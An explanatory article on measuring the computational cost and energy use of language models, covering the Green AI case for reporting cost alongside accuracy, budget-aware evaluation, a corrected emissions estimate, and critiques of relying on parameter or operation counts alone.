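# The Green AI argument for reporting computational cost, and whether small models are more efficient

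## What it costs to run a language model: operations, memory, time and energy

Green AI is artificial-intelligence research that takes computational cost into account and treats efficiency as a criterion alongside accuracy. Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni introduced the term in 2019. They contrasted it with Red AI, research that uses large amounts of computation to improve accuracy while disregarding the cost, and they asked that papers report the computational cost of a result as well as its accuracy. People who share their concern often add that small models are more efficient. Both the request and the claim depend on what computational cost means. For a language model, it can mean arithmetic, memory, time or energy, and a model that uses little of one can use a lot of another.

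### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI estimates that a token is roughly four characters of English, so 100 tokens make about 75 words. The model's parameters, also called weights, are numbers that determine how it calculates these probabilities, and they are set by training. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024 and used as the example below, has 8 billion parameters.

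No fixed parameter count separates small models from large ones. In 2019 a large model had hundreds of millions of parameters. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, say the leading models have grown more than a thousandfold since then. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts a model with 70 billion parameters among the "smaller" ones, next to a flagship with 405 billion. A claim about small models therefore means little unless it gives their parameter counts.

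A model uses computation in training and in inference. Training repeats one cycle many times, and *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) breaks that cycle into steps. The computer runs a batch of examples forward through the model, works backward through the same calculation to find how a change in each parameter would affect the error, and then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token of existing text. Inference, the use of the finished model, needs only the forward pass and leaves the parameters fixed.

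In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so training takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND in total for a training text of D tokens.

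Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens. The training rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the number Meta reports. The amount of training data makes a large difference, even between models of the same size. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual training text, applies the rule to two 8-billion-parameter models. Llama's 8B model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, while Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, trained on 36 trillion, took 1.7 × 10²⁴.

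Both rules leave out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the earlier ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that attention typically took less than a tenth of the total computation in models of the time. Leaving it out makes little difference for short texts, but attention can account for most of the computation when a prompt runs to a hundred thousand tokens.

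By these two rules, training a model on a given number of tokens takes as much arithmetic as processing three times as many at inference. For Llama 3 8B, that is 45 trillion tokens of prompts and answers. Whether training or inference takes more computation in total depends on how much people use the model. At Google, inference accounted for about three fifths of the energy used for machine learning, according to figures cited in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026).

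### Why a single request keeps the chip waiting

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, because they are all available from the start. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Every new token requires another full pass through the model.

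The system stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the quantities that attention uses) so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares the cache to a private notebook, since each conversation has its own, it grows with every token, and the chip has to reread all of it at every step of decode. For Llama 3 8B, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 537 megabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes (GB) at 128,000, which is more than the model occupies.

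Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 GB at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. They fit in the 80 GB of memory on an H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that NVIDIA builds for data centres. The model uses every parameter to produce each token, so the chip must read all 16 GB each time. At the memory speed NVIDIA lists for the H100, 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes about 4.8 milliseconds.

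The arithmetic is much quicker. It takes 2 × 8 billion, or 16 billion, operations. The chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ per second (989 trillion, in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*), so the arithmetic needs about 0.016 milliseconds. NVIDIA's product page lists twice that rate, but the higher figure assumes sparsity, a pattern of zeros among the weights that lets the chip skip part of the work (NVIDIA, 2024, datasheet footnote).

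Reading from memory and arithmetic overlap, so the slower of the two determines how long a request takes. Here the reading takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic. A chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would therefore be almost no faster on a single request, which we couldn't tell from operation counts alone.

Real systems are slower than the theoretical minimum of 4.8 milliseconds per step. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 with one request at a time, and each step took about 16 milliseconds, more than three times the minimum. Chen attributes the gap to the time the CPU needs to launch the many small operations in each step. Removing most of that overhead in a test with a similar model made decoding 1.26 times faster, so launch time explains some of the gap but evidently not all of it.

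### Batching

Since the chip has to read the weights anyway, it may as well use them for several people at once. This is batching: the system advances many requests together, one token each, and they share each reading of the weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the simplest case in a formula:

time per step = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, B the rate at which the chip reads memory, b the number of requests in the batch, and C the number of operations per second. The first term, the time spent reading memory, does not depend on b, so extra requests add almost no time until the second term is as large as the first. With the H100's figures, that happens at about 295 requests.

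The formula assumes short texts and ignores the KV cache, which the requests cannot share. After loading the weights, the H100 has 64 GB left for the cache, enough for about 119 conversations of 4,000 tokens each. With that many conversations, each step must read the full 80 GB, which takes 24 milliseconds and yields 119 tokens, or 0.2 milliseconds of chip time per token. A single conversation of that length would take 4.9 milliseconds per token. Running the conversations together therefore reduces chip time per token by a factor of about 25, but each user waits roughly five times as long for the next token.

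*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off using two terms common in this literature, latency and throughput. Latency is how long one user waits, and throughput is how many tokens the system processes per second. Small batches give the lowest latency but cost more per token, so an operator with a million documents to summarise overnight would use large batches instead.

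### Watts, joules and watt-hours

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. The energy used to produce an answer is the average power multiplied by the time taken. *Bench360* (2025), a benchmark for models on local hardware, calculates it this way, multiplying watts by seconds and dividing by 3,600 to get watt-hours.

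In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) measured the energy use of a model the size of the one in the example. They had Llama 3.1 8B reply to 10,000 conversations that end with a user's "thank you", one at a time, on an H100. The chip drew 684 watts during prefill and 293 during decode, when much of it sat idle waiting for memory. Each token of the reply took about 26 milliseconds and therefore used about 7.6 joules, or 0.0021 watt-hours. A whole reply used an average of 0.245 watt-hours, including the energy used by the CPU and its memory, which is enough to run a 5-watt bulb for nearly three minutes.

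The decode phase draws little power but still uses a lot of energy because it lasts so long. According to the energy formulas that Delavande and colleagues fitted to their data, each additional token of answer uses about 35 times as much energy as each additional token of prompt.

They also stored the model at 32 bits per parameter, which doubles its size and raises the minimum reading time to about 9.6 milliseconds. Their time of 26 milliseconds is close to three times that minimum, much as in Chen's tests. Both set-ups handled one request at a time, so neither resembles a busy commercial service.

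Moving data also takes energy. Patel and Singh cite estimates of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for fetching 64 bits from memory outside the processor, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. A chip also draws considerable power however few requests it serves. Batching spreads both uses of energy across many requests. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured three- to fivefold reductions in energy per token from batching.

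### What changes the bill

A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its parameters into blocks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion, the "active" ones, for each token. For such models, N in the two rules stands for the active parameters. All the parameters must still stay in memory, and Mixtral's take up 93 GB at 16 bits each, too much for one H100. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, used 3.56 times less energy per token than a "dense" (ordinary) model with 32 billion. A larger Qwen model, with 22 billion active parameters out of 235 billion, used more energy per token than the dense model because it needed more chips to hold its parameters.

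Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the weights of Llama 3 8B shrink from 16 GB to 4 GB, and the minimum time needed to read them falls from 4.8 milliseconds to 1.2. In practice, the gain depends on the software and the load. With many requests at once, Yang and Armour measured about a quarter less energy use at 8 bits, with hardly any change in test scores. But Chung and colleagues found that at batches of 8 to 16, the 8-bit versions used up to 56 percent more energy than the 16-bit ones.

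In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". These outputs contain more information than raw text because they can include the probability of every candidate for the next token. *AdditiveLLM* (2025), an engineering paper that adapts Llama 3.2 1B, reports that Meta made the model partly in this way, with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models as teachers.

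A model uses more resources in reasoning mode, or thinking, because it writes out a long working before its answer, often without showing it to the user. Each token of the working takes as much computation as a token of the answer. Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs of configurations, with the same weights and hardware within each pair, and found that turning thinking on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. Long workings also enlarge the KV cache, which leaves room for fewer requests in a batch and so raises the energy used per token.

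### Comparing models on two scales at once

When one model has higher quality and another uses fewer resources, the standard tool for comparing their efficiency is the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no alternative beats it on either quality or resource use without doing worse on the other.

In an invented example, Model A answers 70 percent of a set of questions correctly and uses 1 watt-hour per question, Model B answers 80 percent correctly and uses 4 watt-hours, and Model C answers 78 percent correctly and uses 6. C is off the frontier because B is more accurate and uses less energy, so someone who cares only about accuracy and energy has no reason to choose C. A and B are both on the frontier. B is ten percentage points more accurate than A but uses three more watt-hours per question, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong answer is. The frontier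 applies only to the models as measured. If an engineer cut C's energy use to 3 watt-hours per question, C would join A and B on it.

Yang and Armour do not use the simpler method of dividing the score by the energy, because that ratio can favour models that use little energy but perform badly. A fourth model that got 10 percent right using a tenth of a watt-hour would get 100 points per watt-hour, compared with 70 for A and 20 for B.

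## The Green AI case for reporting cost alongside accuracy

Placing a model on a Pareto frontier requires measures of both its quality and its computational cost, but in 2019 AI papers rarely reported the latter. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked researchers to report it and conference reviewers to give credit for efficiency, so that a paper could succeed by matching an existing accuracy with less computation.

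### From rising computation to a reporting rule

The Green AI argument starts from the growth in computation used for training. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the computation behind the most demanding training runs rose 300,000-fold in the six years or so after 2012. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, trained on two graphics processors for less than a week in 2012. OpenAI's analysts counted operations where a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise estimated them from the number of chips and the days of training. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with a rise of this size. The rise amounts to about 18 doublings, one every 3.4 months. Between 1959 and 2012, computation doubled about every two years, which would have produced a sixfold rise over the same period.

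Growth in training compute has since slowed only slightly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

Schwartz and colleagues next argue that larger models bring diminishing returns. They say performance grows at best logarithmically with size, so each equal gain requires multiplying the size by the same factor again. If a tenfold increase raises accuracy by two percentage points, the next two points need another tenfold increase. They see the same pattern with more training data and more experiments. Their clearest example is from image recognition, where the ResNeXt network used almost 35 percent more operations per image than its predecessor, ResNet, and was half a point more accurate.

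A half-point gain in accuracy can still be worth 35 percent more computation. Going from 99 to 99.5 percent halves the number of mistakes, which in some uses would justify a far larger increase. Schwartz and colleagues accept that more computation still improves results, though with diminishing returns. They object that readers can't judge whether a gain is worthwhile unless papers report how much computation it took.

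"Green AI" argues that expensive AI research harms everyone through its carbon emissions and excludes researchers without money, who can neither repeat the experiments nor compete with them. Grover, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters from the authors' own institute, was trained for two weeks on 256 of Google's TPU chips at an estimated cost of $25,000. The paper's stated aim is that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" should be able to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

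Schwartz and colleagues argue that leaderboards, the public rankings of models by test score, make matters worse because they typically leave out cost. To see how widespread the focus on accuracy was, they examined 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted the main contribution each paper claimed. Accuracy was the target in 90 percent of the papers from ACL (language), 80 percent of those from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75 percent of those from CVPR (computer vision). Only 10 percent at ACL and 20 percent at CVPR claimed a gain in efficiency. At NeurIPS 55 percent did, but many of those papers contained mathematical results about how quickly a method converges, not savings on a real machine.

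The sample is small. If the papers were split equally among the three conferences, a single paper changes a conference's percentage by five points. The survey also records what researchers were aiming for, not whether they disclosed computational cost, and a paper focused on accuracy can still report its running time.

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper with three of the same authors, provides better evidence of non-disclosure. It checked 50 randomly chosen experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, another language conference. Only 18 percent described the hardware, 14 percent gave a running time, and 10 percent said how many trials the researchers had run. By contrast, 74 percent gave at least some of the settings that had worked best, so readers learned mostly about the best run and little about the search that found it.

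### The cost equation

Schwartz and colleagues sum up the cost of a research result in one line:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

The cost of a result is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments with different hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as how far each training step shifts the parameters.

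Suppose a hypothetical project trains a model with 100 million parameters on a million examples of 500 tokens each. At six operations per parameter per token, training on one example (E) takes 6 × 100 million × 500, or 3 × 10¹¹ operations, so one training run takes 3 × 10¹⁷. If the researchers try 50 settings, the project takes 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a paper that describes only the final run covers 2 percent of them.

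Because the quantities are multiplied together, an increase in one can cancel a reduction in another. Halving the number of parameters halves E, but if the smaller model is harder to tune and needs 150 trials instead of 50, the project uses 1.5 times as much computation.

H, the number of hyperparameter experiments, can be very large in practice. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum analyzed the logs of a sentence-analysis model in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing) (2019). Strubell and others had published the model the year before. Training it once took about 120 hours on one GPU. Developing it took 4,789 training jobs over six months and about 240,000 GPU hours, 2,000 times as much. At cloud prices, training the model once would cost $52 to $175, and the whole project would cost $103,000 to $350,000.

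The equation is a simplification, as Schwartz and colleagues say. Each example takes more computation under some settings than others, and a run that passes through the data three times takes three times as much computation as a run with one pass. The equation also covers only the production of a result. Once a company puts a model into service, efficient inference can matter more than efficient training, and the equation has no term for the number of people who use the model.

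### Why operation count

A published computational cost figure helps other researchers only if they can compare it with their own. Schwartz and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that stays the same across laboratories, dates and hardware, and they considered five candidates.

Green AI aims primarily to reduce carbon emissions, but the same training run causes different emissions depending on where and when it happens, because the mix of power stations varies. Electricity use avoids this problem, and many GPUs report it, but it still depends on the chip. Running time also depends on the chip, as well as on the number of processor cores and whatever else the machine is doing.

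A model's parameter count doesn't depend on hardware and indicates memory use well, but it is a poor guide to computation because models use their parameters in different ways. AlexNet, for example, has more parameters than ResNet but needs far fewer operations per image.

The remaining measure was the operation count, which researchers calculate by assigning an amount of work to an addition and a multiplication and using those to work out the total for every larger step. Multiplying a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers by a list of 1,000, for example, takes a million multiplications and almost as many additions on any machine. In 2019 Schwartz and colleagues gave three reasons for preferring this measure: it is tied to the energy a computation uses, it doesn't depend on hardware, and it is "strongly correlated" with running time.

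The revised version of "Green AI", published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020, qualifies the earlier claim about running time by saying that the operation count is "often" correlated with it. It adds that the count doesn't always track time or energy, because it leaves out the energy used to move data between components. Both versions note that the count ignores memory and that two programs for the same model can do very different amounts of work.

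This is a bigger concession than the change of wording suggests. Operation counts are comparable across machines because they exclude the effects of hardware, including delays such as reading the weights, which takes up most of the time in a single request to Llama 3 8B. What remains of the 2019 case is that researchers can use operation counts to compare how much arithmetic their methods need, though not the resources needed to run them.

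The revision also changed the definition of Green AI. In 2019 the term meant research that produces new results "without increasing computational cost, and ideally reducing it". By 2020 it meant research that takes computational cost into account and encourages reducing it. An experiment that uses a lot of computation fails the earlier definition but could meet the later one if the researchers disclose the cost and look for ways to reduce it.

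Schwartz and colleagues, who coined the term Green AI, observe in the 2019 preprint that much of the existing work on efficiency reduces only the cost of processing a single example. They add in a footnote that creating smaller models often leads to longer running times, so the different savings may conflict. They give no figures for this and cite only a paper on robot vision, but they did not treat "small" and "efficient" as the same thing.

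### Reporting the search as well as the winner

*Green AI* also recommends reporting a curve that shows how good a result researchers can expect for a given budget, and *Show Your Work* supplies the method. Researchers usually train many versions of a model with different settings, score each on validation data (examples set aside for choosing between versions), and report the best score. Someone who can train only a few versions will probably do worse, and the best score alone doesn't show by how much.

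Suppose the researchers ran B trials with randomly chosen settings and ranked the scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B. The estimate of the best score from a smaller number of trials, n, is:

expected best of n = the sum, over every i from 1 to B, of vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

The term (i/B)ⁿ is the chance that n scores drawn at random from the B scores are all no higher than vᵢ. Subtracting the same chance for the next lower score gives the chance that vᵢ is the best of the n. The calculation uses trials the researchers have already run, so they don't need to run any more.

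In an invented example, Model A scores 70, 71, 72 and 73 in four trials and Model B scores 50, 60, 72 and 80. By the usual practice B wins, 80 to 73. The formula gives a different picture:

| Number of trials | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 65.5 |
| 2 | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 76.7 |

Someone who can afford one trial should choose A, and someone who can afford three should choose B.

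Which of two real models is more accurate can also depend on the budget. The paper reports 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a convolutional neural network at rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network was better beyond that. Measuring the budget in trials favours the network, because one of its training runs took 39 seconds on a GPU, while logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. The paper accepts time as an alternative unit and uses it in another comparison, where the best of three ways of representing words changed as the budget grew from under two hours to ten days.

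They also used the curve to estimate budgets that earlier papers had not reported. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, random search needed about 18 days of GPU time before the expected score matched the published one. The original researchers may have used less if experience led them to good settings quickly. The curve also depends on the range of settings searched, which gives well-known models an advantage because years of use have shown which ranges work well.

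Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula gives too low a figure on average, because it allows the same trial to come up twice in a draw. Their correction uses each trial at most once. In the invented example, the corrected figures for two trials are 72.3 for A and 74.0 for B, so the ranking reverses. They found the same kind of reversal in simulations based on two real document classifiers.

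Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues replied a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They accepted that their formula was biased but showed that the corrected one varies more from one set of trials to the next. In their test with 15 to 30 trials, the corrected formula led to choosing the worse of two models more often. With 100 trials, the curves nearly coincided. Both sides agree that researchers should report their budgets. The dispute is a reason to publish the individual scores as well, so that readers can apply either formula.

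### The estimate that was 88 times too high

When researchers don't report computational cost, others estimate it, and the best-known estimate in this field was badly wrong. It came from Strubell and colleagues, who wanted an example of neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of network designs to find a good one. They chose a search at Google that had found the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the network design that language models use. Google's researchers had reported a total of 979 million training steps but no energy figure.

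Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step trained the large version of the standard Transformer on eight P100 GPUs, which takes 84 hours for 300,000 steps. At that rate, the search would take 274,120 hours. They multiplied this by an estimated power of about 1.5 kilowatts and by 1.58, the average overhead for cooling and other equipment in data centres, to get 656,347 kilowatt-hours. At the average emissions of US electricity, that would produce 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of carbon dioxide equivalent. Their table listed this alongside the lifetime emissions of a car including fuel, 126,000 pounds, and the comparison to five cars became famous.

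Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's actual emissions at 3.2 tons, 88 times lower than the earlier estimate. Most of them worked at Google, and some had run the search themselves. Most of the gap came from a misunderstanding about what the search had trained. To save time, it had used a smaller Transformer and processed an eighth as much data at each step. Correcting for this divides the estimate by 18.7, to 15.2 tons. The remaining factor of nearly five came from Google's more efficient chips and from a data centre with an energy overhead of 10 percent instead of 58.

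Strubell and colleagues' own table shows a sign of the misunderstanding. Besides the GPU estimate, it lists the same search as taking 32,623 hours on a single TPU, a figure they derived from the smaller model's training time. The GPU estimate comes to 67 times as many chip hours. They had no public figure for the TPU's power, so they calculated emissions only from the GPU estimate, which used the wrong model.

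Patterson and colleagues had an interest in correcting the estimate downward, but anyone can check their factor of 18.7 against the published description of the search. The remaining factor of five rests largely on Google's own measurements. They did not blame Strubell's team, conceding that the necessary details were scattered across several subsections of the Google paper. They concluded that researchers should measure and publish their energy use themselves.

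An operation count from the original researchers would have removed most of the error. Patterson and colleagues put the count at 2.91 × 10²¹, and if the paper had included it, nobody could have mistaken the small model for the large one. The count would not have revealed the factor of five that came from chips and data centers. The episode therefore supports reporting cost more strongly than it supports using operation count as the measure.

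Readers then added their own mistake by assuming that training any AI model emits this much. In the same table, one training run of the large Transformer emits 192 pounds, about 3,000 times less than the search. A search also happens once, and many projects can reuse what it finds. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the Evolved Transformer saved 48.5 tons in training a single later chatbot, 15 times what the search had emitted. Even Schwartz misstated the comparison when he told the journalist April Glaser, in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Think Without Polluting*, that the emissions equaled "five years of driving your car". The estimate was for five cars over their whole lives.

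*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, found the five-cars claim in 9 of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use. But the old estimate is too low for today's largest training runs. Google reported 1,248 tons for its Gemma models, more than four times the estimate, and Meta reported 11,390 tons for the Llama 3 family, 40 times the estimate.

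An 88-fold error is not typical of outside estimates. When Patterson and colleagues compared two online calculators with their own figures, the calculators' results ranged from about half to about two and a half times those figures. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training emissions for models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, reports tests that deliberately left out details. Nine in ten estimates stayed within a factor of about 1.2 when some details were available and within a factor of about 2 when very few were. These methods work when the estimator knows roughly what was run and on what hardware. They can't correct a wrong belief about what the experiment was, and only the people who ran it can reliably say what it was.

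### What the argument rests on

Some of the argument's premises are factual. Computation has grown quickly, and each further gain in accuracy does require more of it. The climate premise was weaker when Schwartz and colleagues wrote. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training four of Google's large language models took less than 0.005 percent of the energy the company used in 2019. That figure covers only the final training runs, not earlier experiments or later use of the models, but it is still a small share. Training runs have since grown much larger.

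The premise about access is partly a judgement of fairness. Many researchers can't afford large experiments, but the view that the field ought to be open to them is a value. Strubell and colleagues add a practical reason, which is that good ideas go to waste when the people who have them lack computing power. Concerns about climate and access can also point to different remedies. Clean electricity would cut emissions without helping a student who can't pay for GPU time. A publicly funded computing centre, which Strubell and colleagues recommend, would help the student but might well increase energy use. Reporting computational cost doesn't directly cut emissions or widen access. It works only if reviewers start to reward efficiency and researchers respond, and in 2019 that was a prediction.

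*Show Your Work* makes a further argument for reporting computational budgets. If a model with a large budget beats one with a small budget, a reader who doesn't know the budgets can't tell whether the better method or the bigger budget explains the result. That would be true even if computation caused no emissions and every student had plenty of it. This argument is the hardest part of the case to reject because it depends only on what a fair comparison requires.

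Schwartz and colleagues call Green AI "a valuable option not an exclusive mandate". Researchers can choose whether to work on efficiency, but the paper suggests that conferences could require them to plot accuracy against computational cost. It doesn't ask anyone to stop training large models. It counts the public release of trained models as a green success because others then don't have to train their own, and a large model that thousands of people reuse may be a sensible use of computation. The argument doesn't favour small models as such either. A smaller model lowers E, but whether the total cost falls depends on how much data and how many trials the model needs, which is a reason to publish those numbers too.

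## The objection that operation and parameter counts mislead

Schwartz and colleagues chose the operation count as their measure in 2019 and conceded a year later that it doesn't always track time or energy. *The Efficiency Misnomer*, a 2021 paper by Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues at Google, extended the objection to parameter counts and speed, arguing that "no single cost indicator is sufficient". A model can look efficient by one measure and inefficient by another, so a paper that reports only the favourable figure can mislead readers, sometimes unintentionally. At the time, language researchers usually reported parameters and vision researchers usually reported operations, and both tended to assume that the other measures would agree.

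### How the ranking reverses

A model that reuses its weights can have fewer parameters without needing fewer operations. An ordinary Transformer gives each layer its own weights, while the Universal Transformer, a variant, applies one layer's weights repeatedly. If each layer has 10 million weights and every token passes through 12 layers, the ordinary model has 120 million parameters and the Universal Transformer has 10 million, yet both need about 240 million operations per token. Sharing weights saves memory during inference but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. It doesn't save much memory in training either, because the computer must still keep the intermediate results of all 12 layers for the backward pass.

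The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, has the opposite profile, with very many parameters and few operations per token. Dehghani and colleagues compared both designs with ordinary Transformers on 64 TPU chips. For a given number of parameters, the Universal Transformer did well and the Switch Transformer did badly. When they plotted quality against operations or speed instead, the order reversed.

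Operations and speed come apart too, often because of a model's shape. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of values a layer handles for each token. A chip can do much of the arithmetic within a wide layer in parallel, but it must finish one layer before it starts the next. To test the effect, Dehghani and colleagues trained small Vision Transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. They made some of the models deeper and others wider. Four of the results show the problem:

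| Model | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Time per image (ms) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D32 | 32 | 65.0 | 2.98 | 0.43 | 58.8 |
| D48 | 48 | 93.4 | 4.43 | 0.64 | 61.8 |
| W3072 | 12 | 101.5 | 4.44 | 0.35 | 58.3 |
| W4096 | 12 | 173.1 | 7.80 | 0.68 | 63.3 |

D48 takes 83 percent longer per image than W3072, although the two need almost the same number of operations. A reader who saw only the operation counts and accuracy would have no reason to choose W3072, because D48 is 3.5 points more accurate. D32 is also slower than W3072, although it has about a third fewer parameters and operations and is slightly more accurate. W4096 needs 76 percent more operations than D48 but takes only 6 percent more time.

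Parameter counts also leave out how much input a model has to process. One Vision Transformer with 8-pixel patches turns an image into 785 tokens, has 86.5 million parameters and takes 7.17 milliseconds. With 64-pixel patches, it has 17 tokens and takes 0.11 milliseconds, which is about 65 times faster, although its parameter count rises to 95.3 million. Parameter count is therefore not a reliable guide to speed, though the comparison leaves out accuracy and so can't show which version is the better choice.

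A search for efficient designs can go wrong in the same way if it optimises only one figure. EfficientNets are image-recognition networks found by an automated search for designs with few operations. They were on the Pareto frontier when Dehghani and colleagues plotted accuracy against parameters or operations, but on a V100 GPU the Swin Transformers offered the best accuracy for a given speed.

### Matching two models by one figure

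Researchers often try to make a comparison fair by giving both models the same number of parameters, but this can fail. For example, ByT5, a language model that processes text byte by byte, doesn't need the large vocabulary table that ordinary models use, so its developers enlarged the rest of the network to keep the parameter count the same. Looking up a word in a table takes almost no computation, but extra depth and width take a lot, so the "small" and "base" versions of ByT5 are much slower than ordinary models with the same labels.

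Matching models by operation count can also mislead. The Perceiver IO paper compared its model with BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, at equal computation. This meant shrinking BERT to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Dehghani and colleagues object that such a small baseline was bound to do badly. When no single match is fair, they recommend showing several matched comparisons.

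### "Almost as good at a fraction of the training cost"

*The Efficiency Misnomer* also rejects a common claim about training, that a new method performs almost as well as an established one with much less training. Suppose an established method reaches 80 percent accuracy after 100 hours and a new one reaches 79 percent after 10. The people who developed the established method were probably trying to get the highest final accuracy, and nobody tested what it could do in 10 hours. With settings chosen for a short run, it might reach 79.5 percent in that time.

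Training settings can make even a single model look more or less efficient. Dehghani and colleagues reproduce training curves for a large ResNet that its developers trained on both a short and a long schedule. The short schedule lowers the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, much earlier. Accuracy then rises sooner but levels off well below what the long schedule eventually reaches. Someone who compared the two runs without knowing that their schedules differed could credit a new method with a saving that came entirely from the schedule.

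They accept a claim of higher accuracy with less total training computation. A claim of slightly lower accuracy needs a baseline tuned for the same small budget. If reviewers give credit for efficiency, a paper can gain from a baseline that wastes computation. Fixing the model and the target accuracy, as the MLPerf benchmark does, makes this harder. Even then, the method that reaches the target first may be slower to reach a slightly higher one, or may never reach it.

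### When the chip waits for the software

Depth slows a model down partly because of the software that runs it. In *The Framework Tax* (2023), Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues including Strubell timed neural networks in three frameworks, the software libraries that turn a model's design into instructions for a chip. They mainly tested BERT and ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on seven NVIDIA GPUs from three generations. They fed BERT random sequences of 128 tokens and averaged 100 runs after a warm-up.

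In PyTorch, the framework most researchers used, the CPU launches each operation on the GPU separately. If the input is small, the GPU finishes each operation before the CPU has launched the next and sits idle in between. The total time then depends on the number of launches and hardly at all on the amount of arithmetic in each operation. BERT took 13.6 milliseconds to process one text of 128 tokens, and 13.4 milliseconds to process either four such texts together or a single text of 512 tokens. A version of BERT twice as wide, which needs roughly four times as much arithmetic, also took 13.4 milliseconds.

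A design that reduces arithmetic by adding steps can run slower. The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the layers. It needs 42 percent fewer arithmetic operations than BERT for similar accuracy, and it trains 33 percent faster. At inference it was slower than BERT because the CPU had to launch the extra shortening steps, and it remained slower at larger batch sizes. MobileBERT and SqueezeBERT, designed to use few arithmetic operations, were slower than BERT on small batches and faster on large ones.

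A faster chip doesn't help if it is mostly idle. BERT processed single texts more slowly on an A100 than on the older V100, although the A100's peak arithmetic speed is 2.75 times as high. But better software did help with single inputs. ONNX Runtime, a framework that prepares the whole calculation in advance, was on average 71 percent faster than PyTorch. At batch sizes above 16, the framework made little difference. Even at those sizes, Fernandez and colleagues found that operation counts predicted time poorly, because some kinds of operation run much more slowly than others.

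These timings were made with 2023 software, on models far smaller than today's. They cover only latency, and the paper warns that its conclusions may not apply to energy. Chen's timings of Llama 3.1 8B show that the overhead remains, but it accounts for a smaller part of the delay when billions of weights must be read at every step.

### Equal operations, unequal times

Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla (2021), in *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations*, compared the running times of a dense layer, which uses each weight once per input, and convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. They sized every layer to need 327.68 million operations and timed each one 2,000 times on a laptop GPU. The dense layer took 6.40 milliseconds, while a convolution over 16 positions took 0.45 milliseconds, about one-fourteenth as long.

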